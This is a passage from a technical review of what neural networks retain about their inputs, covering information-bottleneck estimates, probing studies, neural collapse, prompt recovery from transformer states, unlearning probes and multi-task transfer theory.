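A model with one hidden unit explains the difference. The unit multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight and applies tanh, and the experimenter sorts the result into 30 bins. With a weight of 1, about 9% of inputs land in the two outermost bins. With a weight of 100, about 99% do, and the estimated information falls to roughly one bit. But tanh never gives two different inputs the same output, so in exact arithmetic one could still work out the input from the output. As training enlarges the weights of a tanh network, the estimate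 falls because the bins are too coarse to separate outputs that still differ.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether random batches cause compression and whether compression improves generalisation, and neither claim held up. Tanh networks trained on the full dataset at every step, with no randomness from batches, compressed just as much. Other tanh networks compressed and still did poorly on new examples.

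One of their experiments does support a narrower form of the hypothesis. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the answer, and assumed a fixed amount of noise in the hidden layer when measuring information. Information about the other 70 inputs first rose, then fell while the network was still fitting the answers. Information about the input as a whole showed no such decline, so the fall would not have shown up in a measurement of total information.

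Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the true mutual information in the original experiment could not have changed. For almost every setting of the weights, a noise-free tanh network gives each of the 4,096 patterns its own internal state, so each layer holds all 12 bits throughout training. The estimate approaches 12 bits as the bins shrink. If the input can vary continuously, the true mutual information is infinite. Even a layer with few units can keep everything, because its outputs can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

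To get a measure of information that could change, Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden unit during both training and use. A little noise barely affected accuracy, with a digit classifier making about 50 errors without it and 51 at a noise level of 0.1. In these networks, information about the input sometimes fell during training. It fell as the hidden states for inputs of the same class clustered more tightly and rose when they spread out. For example, four equally likely, well-separated states carry two bits. If three of them move so close together that the noise blurs them into one, only 0.81 bits remain. Clusters also formed in networks without noise, and the old binned estimates turned out to measure this clustering.

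This changes what the two-phase result implies about irrelevant information. Clustering makes the differences within a class small, so a coarse or noisy measurement misses them. In the noise-free networks, the information was still present but had become harder to read out.

Later work has continued the dispute without restoring the original claim. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) accepts that the true mutual information is uninformative in noise-free networks but still treats the fall in the binned estimate as meaningful. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) cites a review by Geiger that finds the absence of compression more likely, and work by Lorenzen and colleagues that found compression consistently only in the output layer. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal,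 Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested five activation functions and found compression only for tanh with the standard measure, but for all five with a new one. The new measure is based on synergy, the information that inputs provide only in combination, so a fall in it does not mean that the layers lost information about the input.

The theory linking compression to generalisation has also needed revision. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an encoder that memorises the answers to its training examples and still counts as compressed by the classical measure. A network can have very compact representations because its weights have memorised so much, so newer theory adds a second penalty for how strongly the encoder itself depends on the training data.

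### Language models near the bound

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in OLMo2, a family of large language models whose developers publish copies saved at intervals during training. In the 7-billion-weight version, the states first gained information about the text that follows. Then, at about the time the prediction error levelled off, they slowly lost information about the text that came before. The 32-billion version followed a similar path. The 1-billion version completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted away from the bound.

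They also compared finished models from several families, and most lay near the bound. They divided each model's information about the following text by its information about the preceding text, a ratio they call optimality. Across 47 models, optimality had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. Information about the following text alone had almost no correlation with performance (0.08).

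Estimating these quantities for states with thousands of dimensions requires drastic simplification. Conklin and colleagues first rescale every state to the same length, so only its direction counts. They then choose 100 random directions and describe each state by 100 shares that add up to one, with larger shares for the directions it lies closer to. Averaging these shares over many states gives a distribution, and its entropy measures how widely the states spread. To find the information about the current word, they compare the spread of all states with the typical spread of states at the same word. They repeat this for every layer and average the results. With 100 directions, the estimate can't exceed about 6.6 bits per layer, even if the states hold more information.

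The labels are coarse as well. Long passages almost never repeat, so the calculation can't use the whole preceding text as X. Instead, it uses the last one to four tokens, including the current one, as X and an equally short stretch of the following text as Y. If a state holds a name from 300 tokens earlier, that barely affects the calculation.

The bound, the line where I(X;Z) equals I(Z;Y), is also a simplification. In the four-input example, the smallest sufficient summary records the exact pair, yet its ratio is only 0.53 because the answer remains uncertain even when the input is known. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the true limit can lie below their line. The line is not a strict limit for short labels either, since a state can draw information about the next words from text that the label leaves out. Some of the four-token estimates cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues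 attribute to sparse data.

They state that their figures are for comparing models on the same data, and don't estimate the true entropy of a model's states. The comparison shows that larger models trained for long enough organise the directions of their states less around the current word, relative to what those directions reveal about the text ahead. It doesn't show that the other details of the prompt are gone.

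### Recovering the prompt

In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that an idealised transformer preserves every detail of the prompt in its final state at the last token, from which it predicts the next token. If the weights start at random values, then with probability one any two different prompts lead to different last-token states, and this remains true after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

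Nikolaou and colleagues prove this by treating the distance between two prompts' last-token states as a function of the weights. The standard parts of a transformer are so smooth that this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. They construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, which rules out the first possibility. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of landing in that set. Training could make the two states identical only by moving a region with volume into a set with none, and they prove that gradient steps of moderate size don't do this. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all of them at once.

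This argument does not depend on the training questions. A transformer trained to give a single yes/no answer about each prompt would still keep all prompts distinct, as long as it met the same mathematical conditions. Taken literally, the strong form is therefore false for such a model's representation of its current input. The theorem has exceptions, such as a model in which someone has deliberately given two tokens the same starting vector.

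Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from encyclopedia text, web pages and program code, compared about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the smallest distance between two last-token states in the final layer was 0.62, and the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. For two smaller models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. They again found no collisions among the more than 343 billion pairs this produced per model.

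They then turned the theorem into SIPIT, a method for recovering prompts. A state depends only on the current token and those before it, so the method can work from left to right. It tries candidates for the first token, runs the model on each, and keeps the one that reproduces the observed first state. With that token in place, it does the same for the second, and so on. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small in about 28 seconds per prompt.

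In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) studied a different search on the same model. At each position, their method adjusts an artificial token vector until it produces nearly the right state, then looks for the closest real tokens. With 2,000 candidates per position, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token web prompts exactly. With 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustment steps, it recovered 97.5%. Most failures involved common function words, whose vectors have many close neighbours, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in a direct comparison, so the failures came from the search rather than from missing information.

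Both methods require the model's weights and the states at every position. In principle, the last-token state alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave decoding it efficiently to future work.

### Information for a particular reader

A language model can keep its prompt exactly and still look heavily compressed, because the two findings concern different ways of reading its states. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the difference precise. Choose a set V of prediction rules that a reader can apply, such as all linear probes. Each rule gives a probability to every possible answer, and its surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one. Let H_V(Y|Z) be the lowest average surprise that any rule in V achieves when it uses the representation Z. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest it achieves when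 it ignores Z. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, usable information can be far lower. Suppose a layer holds two independent random bits, and the question is whether they are equal. The two bits determine the answer, so the mutual information is one bit. But the best a linear probe can do is give each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer compares the two bits and stores the result, the usable information for linear probes rises to one bit.

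Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can never create mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting an intercepted message. One can also estimate usable information reliably from a moderate number of examples if the rules in V are simple enough, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for states with many dimensions.

Unlike most methods of reading a model's states, SIPIT has a full copy of the model and can test one candidate after another, so it can recover the whole prompt. The 100-direction estimate of Conklin and colleagues is much cruder and detects only broad patterns in where the states point. Training can reduce what a crude method finds without changing what a powerful one recovers, as weight decay did in the bracket-depth transformer.

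The definition also clarifies what an inspector could learn. Recovering a prompt yields only the text, which the inspector will often have already. It might be more interesting to learn whether the model has worked out that a contract in the prompt contains a contradiction. The contract determines the answer, so the last-token state and the prompt contain equal mutual information about it, even if the model never detected the contradiction. A simple probe that could read the contradiction from the state but not from the raw text would reveal the model's work. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version of the measure, which gives the information that a reader can extract from a representation beyond what another variable already provides.

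### What finite precision changes

The proofs of exact preservation assume real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round their numbers, and rounding can delete a difference that training has made small. Just above 1, neighbouring values are about 0.001 apart in a common 16-bit format and about 0.0000001 apart in a 32-bit one. If an irrelevant detail of the input shifts a value in that range by 0.0001, the 16-bit format usually loses the shift, while the 32-bit format preserves it.

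Rounding also makes some of the disputed compression real. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh gives exactly 1 for every number above about 9, so a unit with very large weights gives different inputs the same output. ReLU does this even in exact arithmetic, because it turns every negative number into zero. The ReLU networks in which Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase could therefore discard information without rounding, while the tanh networks that appeared to compress could discard it only through rounding.

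In practice, recovering a prompt from a language model's states depends on how far apart the states are compared with the rounding errors. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still recovers the prompt if the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between the states of competing tokens. They also rounded the weights of several models to 4 bits and found no collisions. In two of these models, SIPIT recovered all 50 ten-token test prompts. Rounding the states themselves to 4 bits would be a harder test.

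However a model is trained, its last-token state can distinguish only a limited number of prompts. A state made of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an arbitrary prompt takes about 17 bits per token to specify. Beyond roughly 3,800 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a last-token state. Most of those prompts would be gibberish, and the theorem's practical success on ordinary text of moderate length is consistent with this limit. The states at all positions together have no such limit, because their number grows with the text.

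The same counting argument puts a much tighter limit on what the weights can keep. Yang and colleagues point out that with finite precision, the information an encoder holds about its training data can't exceed the length of the shortest code for its weights. The 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo2 trained on 4 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, it can store at most about 0.004 bits per training token. A model of this size must therefore lose almost all the detail of its training text, even though it may keep nearly everything about the prompt it is processing.

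## Probing studies: what survives about features no question asked for

Probes can show which details of an input a network has kept, unlike an estimate of total information, because they test for one feature at a time. If researchers control which features the training questions depend on, they can use probes to compare what happens to those features with what happens to the rest.

### Shape, texture and colour

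Hermann and Lampinen made artificial images whose features vary independently. Their Trifeature dataset combines ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of every combination. Each image in their Navon dataset shows a large letter (the shape) built from small copies of another letter (the texture). They trained a network to classify one feature, froze it, and trained linear probes on its upper layers to predict each feature. The networks learned seven values per feature in Trifeature and 23 in Navon, so guessing would be right 14.3% and 4.3% of the time.

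They also probed networks with random, untrained weights, and the probes scored well above chance. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, probes on the last convolutional layer (the last one that scans for local patterns) read colour perfectly. On the Navon images, they read both letters with more than 60% accuracy. In ResNet-50, a much deeper network, accuracy on the Navon images was about 25%.

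In both architectures, training raised the linear probe score for the feature the network had to name, unless that score was already perfect. It lowered the scores for the other features to below the untrained baseline but still above chance, so training suppressed these features without fully erasing them. The lower scores don't show whether some of the information about them was gone or had only become harder for a linear probe to read.

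Some of the loss came from the network's architecture rather than the questions. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed AlexNet's last hidden layers to match the small number of classes, leaving 29 units per layer for Trifeature. Probe scores fell steadily across these layers even in the untrained network.

A useful feature doesn't always survive training. In one version of the Trifeature dataset, shape and colour always went together, so the network could predict the label from either. After training, probes read colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In two of AlexNet's layers, shape was even less readable than before training. When shape and texture went together, the network favoured shape. The task required only one of the two features, and the network always favoured the one that probes could read more easily before training.

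A further experiment used strings of 32 bits. Half of the bits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a hard feature based on parity (whether a count is odd or even), which requires combining several bits. The network relied on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. Probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network used it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Yet a probe could recover the value of a single input bit with about 80% accuracy, even when that bit was in a half of the input that didn't help predict the label.

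A network can keep much of its raw input and still lack a conclusion it was never rewarded for drawing. What it keeps may also be too inaccurate to work out that conclusion later. If a probe recovers each bit with 80% accuracy and the errors are independent, it gets the parity of two bits right 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). For eight bits, it is right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing.

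### Tense, identity and other unrequested properties

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy looked in language-processing networks for features that the networks' task didn't require. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one training set, the researchers kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses.

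Probe accuracy was nearly the same after both kinds of training. In one typical network, probes identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing. Similar tests on whether a sentence's subject or object was singular also gave nearly equal scores.

Much of this information came from an earlier stage of training. The networks started with word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words) learned from a large body of text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Like the checkerboard network that first learned to report colour, these networks still held information that had helped answer an earlier set of questions.

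In the past-tense experiment, however, the feature never varied during training, so it couldn't disturb the answers and training had no reason to remove it. To test a feature that did vary, the researchers used strings of the letters a and b. The network had to say whether two strings began with the same letter, and half of the strings, chosen at random, also contained a c. The c had no bearing on the answer, but probes still detected it well above chance.

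In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) found that networks trained on faces, places, text and medical records also kept information about features they weren't trained to predict. They trained small neural networks as probes on the last layer before the output. The table compares the probes' accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer.

| Network's task | Probed feature | Guessing | Probe |
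|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Gender of a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Age of a tweet's author | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Score of a review | Which of 137 authors | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| Patient's mortality risk | Patient's age band | 16.0% | 32.5% |

The figure for identity is far too high to come from the gender label, because knowing a person's gender would at best double the success rate of guessing, to 2.8%. Race remained readable even when every training face was of the same race, with accuracy between 60.8% and 62.0%.

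Song and Shmatikov call this "overlearning", which suggests that the networks learned to recognise these attributes. The table alone can't establish that, because it has no untrained baseline, and Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks also scored well above chance. Song and Shmatikov got better evidence by retraining the gender classifier to identify people, using 2–10% as much data as in the original training. It did 7 to 15 percentage points better than a new network trained on the same small sample, so learning gender had built features useful for telling people apart. The medical network showed no consistent gain.

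They also tried to remove the unwanted attributes by penalising them during training, and concluded that overlearning may be unavoidable for some tasks, though their figures are mixed. One penalty cut the probe's accuracy on scene type from 31.0% to 2.3%, but its accuracy on indoor versus outdoor fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%. An attack designed to undo the penalty raised accuracy on scene type to just 3.1%. For the identity of faces, the same penalty left the probe with 10.6% accuracy, which the attack raised to 16.4%. Penalising attributes can therefore remove much of what ordinary training leaves behind, though how much depends on the task.

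### Neural collapse

The strongest evidence of loss comes from image classifiers that keep training after they classify every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied three architectures on seven datasets. As training continued, the last-layer states of all training images in a class converged on the class average. The class averages moved towards the most symmetrical arrangement, with equal lengths and equal angles between every pair. The cosine of this angle approaches −1/(C − 1) for C classes, or about 96 degrees for ten classes.

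If the collapse were complete, the last layer would hold only the image's class, as the strong form of the hypothesis predicts. For ten equally common classes, that is 3.3 bits per image.

Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse does not carry over to new images in a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In several settings, networks with more collapse on their training images did worse when reused for a different task, as one would expect if collapse removes information needed to answer other questions.

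The collapse is not complete even on training images. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a network only on the merged labels. The standard measures showed collapse to five points, but each point consisted of two small clusters, one for each original class. An algorithm that never saw the original labels split each merged class into its two clusters. A linear classifier trained on this split recovered the ten original classes in new images with over 93% accuracy, about the same as the network achieves when trained on all ten labels. The clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

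Both results can be true because the measure of collapse compares the spread within a class to the distance between classes. Suppose two merged classes lie 10 units apart. Within one of them, the dogs lie 0.05 units from the aeroplanes, and each group has a spread of 0.005. The class is so small compared with 10 units that it counts as collapsed, but a linear probe can magnify the difference of 0.05 and separate the groups almost perfectly, although a little noise would destroy that information.

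Dogs and aeroplanes look very different, and Yang and colleagues found that the ten original clusters formed early in training, before training on the five labels moved them closer together. A subtler detail, such as the colour of a dog's collar, might not survive as well.

### A narrow question to a general-purpose model

These classifiers were all trained on a single kind of question. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested three vision-language models with much broader training (Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B), asking them one narrow question at a time. Some were yes/no questions about objects in photographs, which the models had to answer in one word. Others were about computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects, such as a grey rubber cube, and the researchers knew every object's shape, size, colour and material. They also blurred or corrupted copies of the images to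 see when the answers changed.

They probed three kinds of internal data at the point where the model produces its answer:

- The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer, with each layer adding its own output. The researchers used whichever layer gave the best probe.
- A tuned lens is a trained translator that estimates, for each layer, what the model would answer if it stopped there. Following the scores for "Yes" and "No" through all the layers gives a trajectory.
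- The logits are the final scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, from which the model chooses its next word.

The table shows linear probe results on Qwen3-VL-8B. In the column headed "about 70 logits", the probe reads the highest-scoring tokens, two for every layer. The last column simulates an outsider who sees only the top 20 scores for each answer, as some commercial services allow. The bottom row gives the average error in counting the other objects, so lower is better. The other rows give accuracy.

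| Feature | Named in the question | Baseline | Residual stream | Yes/No trajectory | Top 2 logits | About 70 logits | Top 20 visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's shape | Always | 33% | 100% | 93% | 37% | 98% | 64% |
| Target's colour | Sometimes | 12% | 85% | 62% | 14% | 85% | 48% |
| Target's size | Sometimes | 50% | 89% | 81% | 56% | 81% | 67% |
| Target's material | Sometimes | 50% | 84% | 69% | 50% | 71% | 61% |
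| Target's position | Never | 11% | 37% | 21% | 11% | 25% | 16% |
| Person in a photograph | Never | 50% | 94% | 75% | 50% | 73% | 58% |
| Number of other objects | Never | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.78 | 1.27 | 1.55 |

The perfect score for shape is weak evidence of retention, because the question always named the shape and the model could have copied it from there. The rows marked "never" are a better test. They show that the model carried a good deal of unrequested information to the position where it answered, and that almost none of it affected the scores for "Yes" and "No".

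The other two models, LLaVA and Llama, gave similar results. Probes on their residual streams detected a person with 93–94% accuracy and estimated the number of other objects with an average error of about 0.7. The top two logits again predicted whether a person was present no better than chance. With two logits per layer, accuracy rose to 84% for LLaVA and 76% for Llama.

Fedzechkina and colleagues overstate how much the residual stream reveals about a scene. They describe it as revealing nearly everything except the target's position with "near-ceiling accuracy", but of their four probes for the colours, shapes, sizes and materials found among the other objects, two scored 77–87% across the three models and the other two only 56–67%, where chance is 50%. They also say that even the top two logits predict the level of image noise with high accuracy, but in the generated scenes those logits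 reduced the prediction error only from 1.00 to about 0.78.

Each logit is a different weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final state, so every extra logit is another measurement of that state. This is why the scores for other words contain information that the scores for "Yes" and "No" don't. The word "red", for instance, might score slightly higher when something in the picture is red, even though it is far from being the answer. Linear probes given a few hundred logits detected the person with 90–92% accuracy, nearly as well as probes given the residual stream.

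Probe results also depend on the type of probe. When the researchers replaced the linear probe on the Yes/No trajectory with a small convolutional network, accuracy on the person rose from 75% to 90% for Qwen, and from about 70% to at least 90% for the other two models. So the trajectories contained much more information than the linear probes had detected.

These results concern the question a model is answering, not the range of questions it was trained on. Training also rewards a general-purpose model for noticing people and counting objects. The experiment shows that a narrow question doesn't make such a model discard the rest of the picture. To see what happens when all of the training is narrow, we have to return to the small classifiers.

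### What a probe score can establish

A probe score above chance doesn't show that training put the information there, that the model computed it, or that the model uses it. Each claim needs its own comparison.

Comparing a network with an untrained copy shows what training changed. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) uses this baseline to track when features appear in transformers that learn arithmetic and search problems. A second baseline is a network trained without the feature being studied. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) applies it to unlearning, where developers try to make a trained network forget something. After one unlearning method, a CIFAR-10 classifier never gave the forgotten class as its answer, yet a linear probe recovered that class with 74.7% accuracy. The same test on a network retrained without the class gave 45.1%, compared with 10% for chance. More than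 half of the apparent memory therefore reflected general visual features that any similar network would have. After another unlearning method, SCRUB, probe accuracy was 46.0%, almost the same as for the retrained network.

Control tasks test how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called the difference in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity.

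| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and over 20 points on the meaningless one. It could have scored well on the real task by memorising each word's usual part of speech, so its score is poor evidence that ELMo itself represents parts of speech. But a small gap between the two scores (low selectivity) doesn't show that ELMo lacks this information.

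Random labels are not always a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control gives a word the same label everywhere, although a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control therefore rewards memorising and bears little resemblance to language. More recent work designs controls around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. To rule this out, the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes outperform this control in every case.

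Removing a feature tests whether the model uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions in BERT's final state that the probe used, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered state to BERT's word-prediction layer. Deleting any directions might do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

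| Property removed | Guessing the property | Probe before removal | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where phrases start | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical role | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing the boundary information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in an earlier layer and no longer need it by the end. Of the four properties, grammatical role was the hardest for probes to read, and removing it did the most damage. Across all six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with importance.

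The figure for grammatical role is misleading, though, because the method deleted 738 directions from a 768-dimensional state, and removing that many at random was nearly as destructive. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test with two methods that remove only about one direction per category, or 41 in this case. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5% with one and 86.8% with the other, while random removal left it at about 94%. BERT does use grammatical role, but removing it lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points rather than 87.

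These methods remove only the information a linear probe can detect. If removing a property does not hurt BERT's word prediction, the word-prediction layer did not depend on the linear form of that property. Other layers might, and a nonlinear trace of the property may remain.

### Why wide layers and residual connections keep unrewarded information

Training removes a feature mainly when it interferes with the network's answers, and whether it interferes depends partly on the network's capacity. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a very small network designed to compress 16 independent features into a hidden state of four numbers and then reconstruct them. They first trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, while keeping the hidden state's dependence on B fixed. They then let that dependence change and trained the network only on the other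 15 outputs.

The last stage of training neither rewarded nor punished the network for reporting B. But B shared the four numbers with everything else, so it disturbed the other outputs whenever it was present. Training shrank B's contribution to the hidden state from 0.2 to 0.0025.

Samanta and colleagues scored each probe by how often it rated a random input with B higher than a random input without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe's score fell from 0.87 to 0.51. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, fell from 0.93 to 0.72, so some information about B remained. Adding noise equal to 10% of the hidden state's original size lowered the second probe's score to 0.51 too. When the researchers set B to zero in the training inputs, B disturbed nothing, so its contribution stayed at exactly 0.2. The all-past-tense training data left the tense feature unchanged for the same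 reason.

They also derived how much an irrelevant feature adds to the average error:

extra error = (σ² / n) · vᵀHv.

Here v is the feature's contribution to the hidden state, σ² is the feature's variance and n is the number of features. H measures how strongly each direction in the hidden state affects the other outputs. Training shrinks the parts of v that affect those outputs, because they add to the loss, and leaves the rest unchanged. The derivation assumes that the feature is independent of the others and that the rest of the network stays fixed.

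This explains why width matters. In a hidden state of four numbers, 15 outputs can easily cover every direction, leaving none free for an irrelevant feature. In a state of 100 numbers, 15 linear outputs can respond to at most 15 independent directions, which leaves at least 85 free. If a feature starts out pointing in a random direction, about 85% of its squared length lies in free directions, where changing it would not reduce the training loss. The letter-string results in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* fit this account. As the researchers reduced the network from 600 hidden units to 10, it did its task about equally well, but probes became worse at detecting the irrelevant letter c.

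The account has limits in larger networks. Weight decay shrinks unused directions too, and a wide layer in a deep network feeds many later computations, so fewer of its directions are free.

Residual connections also favour retention. An ordinary layer replaces its input x with f(x), so anything f doesn't pass on is lost. A layer with a residual connection outputs x + f(x), which keeps the old state and adds to it. To erase a feature, the layer has to detect it and subtract it exactly, and training encourages this only if the feature hurts performance. Fedzechkina and colleagues cite earlier work which found that residual connections tend to inhibit compression for this reason.

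Suppose a layer adds f(x) to its input x, and changing x by some distance changes f(x) by at most L times that distance, where L is below 1. Two states that enter the layer a distance d apart then leave it at least (1 − L)d apart, so the layer can't erase the difference between them. With L = 0.2, they keep at least 80% of their separation. Ordinary training doesn't keep L below 1, so layers in real models can still merge states in principle.

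Features can become harder to read even in a network with residual connections. Hermann and Lampinen found suppressed features in ResNet-50, which is built from such connections, as well as in AlexNet. Papyan and colleagues observed neural collapse in networks of the same family as ResNet-50. But a ResNet shrinks the image in stages and averages over all positions just before its last layer, whereas a transformer's residual stream keeps the same width throughout. None of these studies trained the same network with and without residual connections, so it isn't clear how much of the retention in language models comes from the connections rather than from width or the breadth of the training questions.

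## Training on many tasks at once: what more questions add

A network trained on one narrow task usually suppresses features that the task doesn't need, though seldom completely. Adding a second task rewards the network for making any further distinctions the new task needs. How much a new task adds depends on how it differs from the others, so a hundred similar tasks can add less than two different ones.

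### One body, several heads

The standard way to train on several tasks at once is to divide the network into a shared body and several heads. The body turns the input into a representation, and each head is a small network that computes the answer to one question from this representation. Each training step updates a head's weights using the gradient of that head's error, and updates the body's weights using the sum of the gradients from all the heads. A feature that only one head in ten needs will therefore still affect the body's weights, unless the other heads' gradients cancel that head's gradient.

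Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, compared this design with training on a single task. They used computer-generated images with known underlying factors, such as an object's shape and colour. Each of ten tasks was to predict a different random function of these factors. After training, they froze the body and trained a decoder to redraw the image from the body's representation. The redrawn images closely resembled the originals when the body had been trained on ten tasks, but were very poor when it had been trained on one task or not at all. The ten-task bodies also kept the factors more separate. The evidence that this separation helps a network do its tasks was less clear, because results varied between image collections.

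### When old tasks help with a new one

Suppose a network has learned t tasks from n examples each. It then learns a new task from m examples by training only a new head and keeping the body fixed. Jonathan Baxter published the first general guarantee for this kind of learning in 2000. In 2016, Maurer and colleagues proved an upper bound on the new task's error that shrinks roughly as 1/√t + 1/√m. The bound doesn't depend on n, so it is no better with a million examples per old task than with a thousand.

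Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, proved a limit that takes every example into account. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

extra error ≤ (1/ν) · √( (C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t) ) + √( C(F) / m ).

The extra error is how far the new head falls short of the best possible predictor. C(H) measures the complexity of the body, roughly the number of quantities that training must determine, and C(F) measures the same for one head. The first term is the error due to an imperfect body, and the second is the error from fitting the new head to only m examples. If C(H) is 10,000 and C(F) is 10, a network with an accurate body needs about a thousandth as many new examples as one trained from scratch.

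The remaining quantity, ν, measures the diversity of the old tasks. If ν is 0.1, the loss that an inaccurate body causes on the worst new task is at most ten times the average loss it causes on the old tasks, plus a small allowance. When ν is close to zero, a body can perform almost perfectly on every old task and still fail on a new one.

When the heads are linear, each task is a column vector a of weights on the body's features. ν is then proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the average of aaᵀ over the tasks, which is large only if the tasks cover every direction. The table gives this eigenvalue for sets of tasks that use two features.

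| Tasks | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) and (0.985, 0.174), which is 10 degrees away | 0.0076 |
| (1, 0) and (2, 0) | 0 |
| 99 copies of (1, 0) and one (0, 1) | 0.01 |

The pair that lies 10 degrees apart needs about 4,300 times as many examples as the perpendicular pair to bring the first term of the limit down to the same size. The tasks (1, 0) and (2, 0) give no guarantee with any amount of data, because neither depends on the second feature. Tripuraneni and colleagues explain that a body can get this feature wrong and still fit the training tasks just as well as one that gets it right. Adding 98 copies of the first task to the perpendicular pair also weakens the guarantee, although a real network wouldn't necessarily do worse, since it would still have all the original examples.

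This is a limit on error, so a large value doesn't prove that the network lost anything, because a body can keep the second feature for other reasons, such as spare width. The proof also assumes that all tasks use the same kinds of input and that one representation can serve them all. *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (2021) extends the idea of diversity to nonlinear heads and to new tasks whose heads are of a different kind from those of the old tasks.

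### Locating a hidden point from yes/no questions

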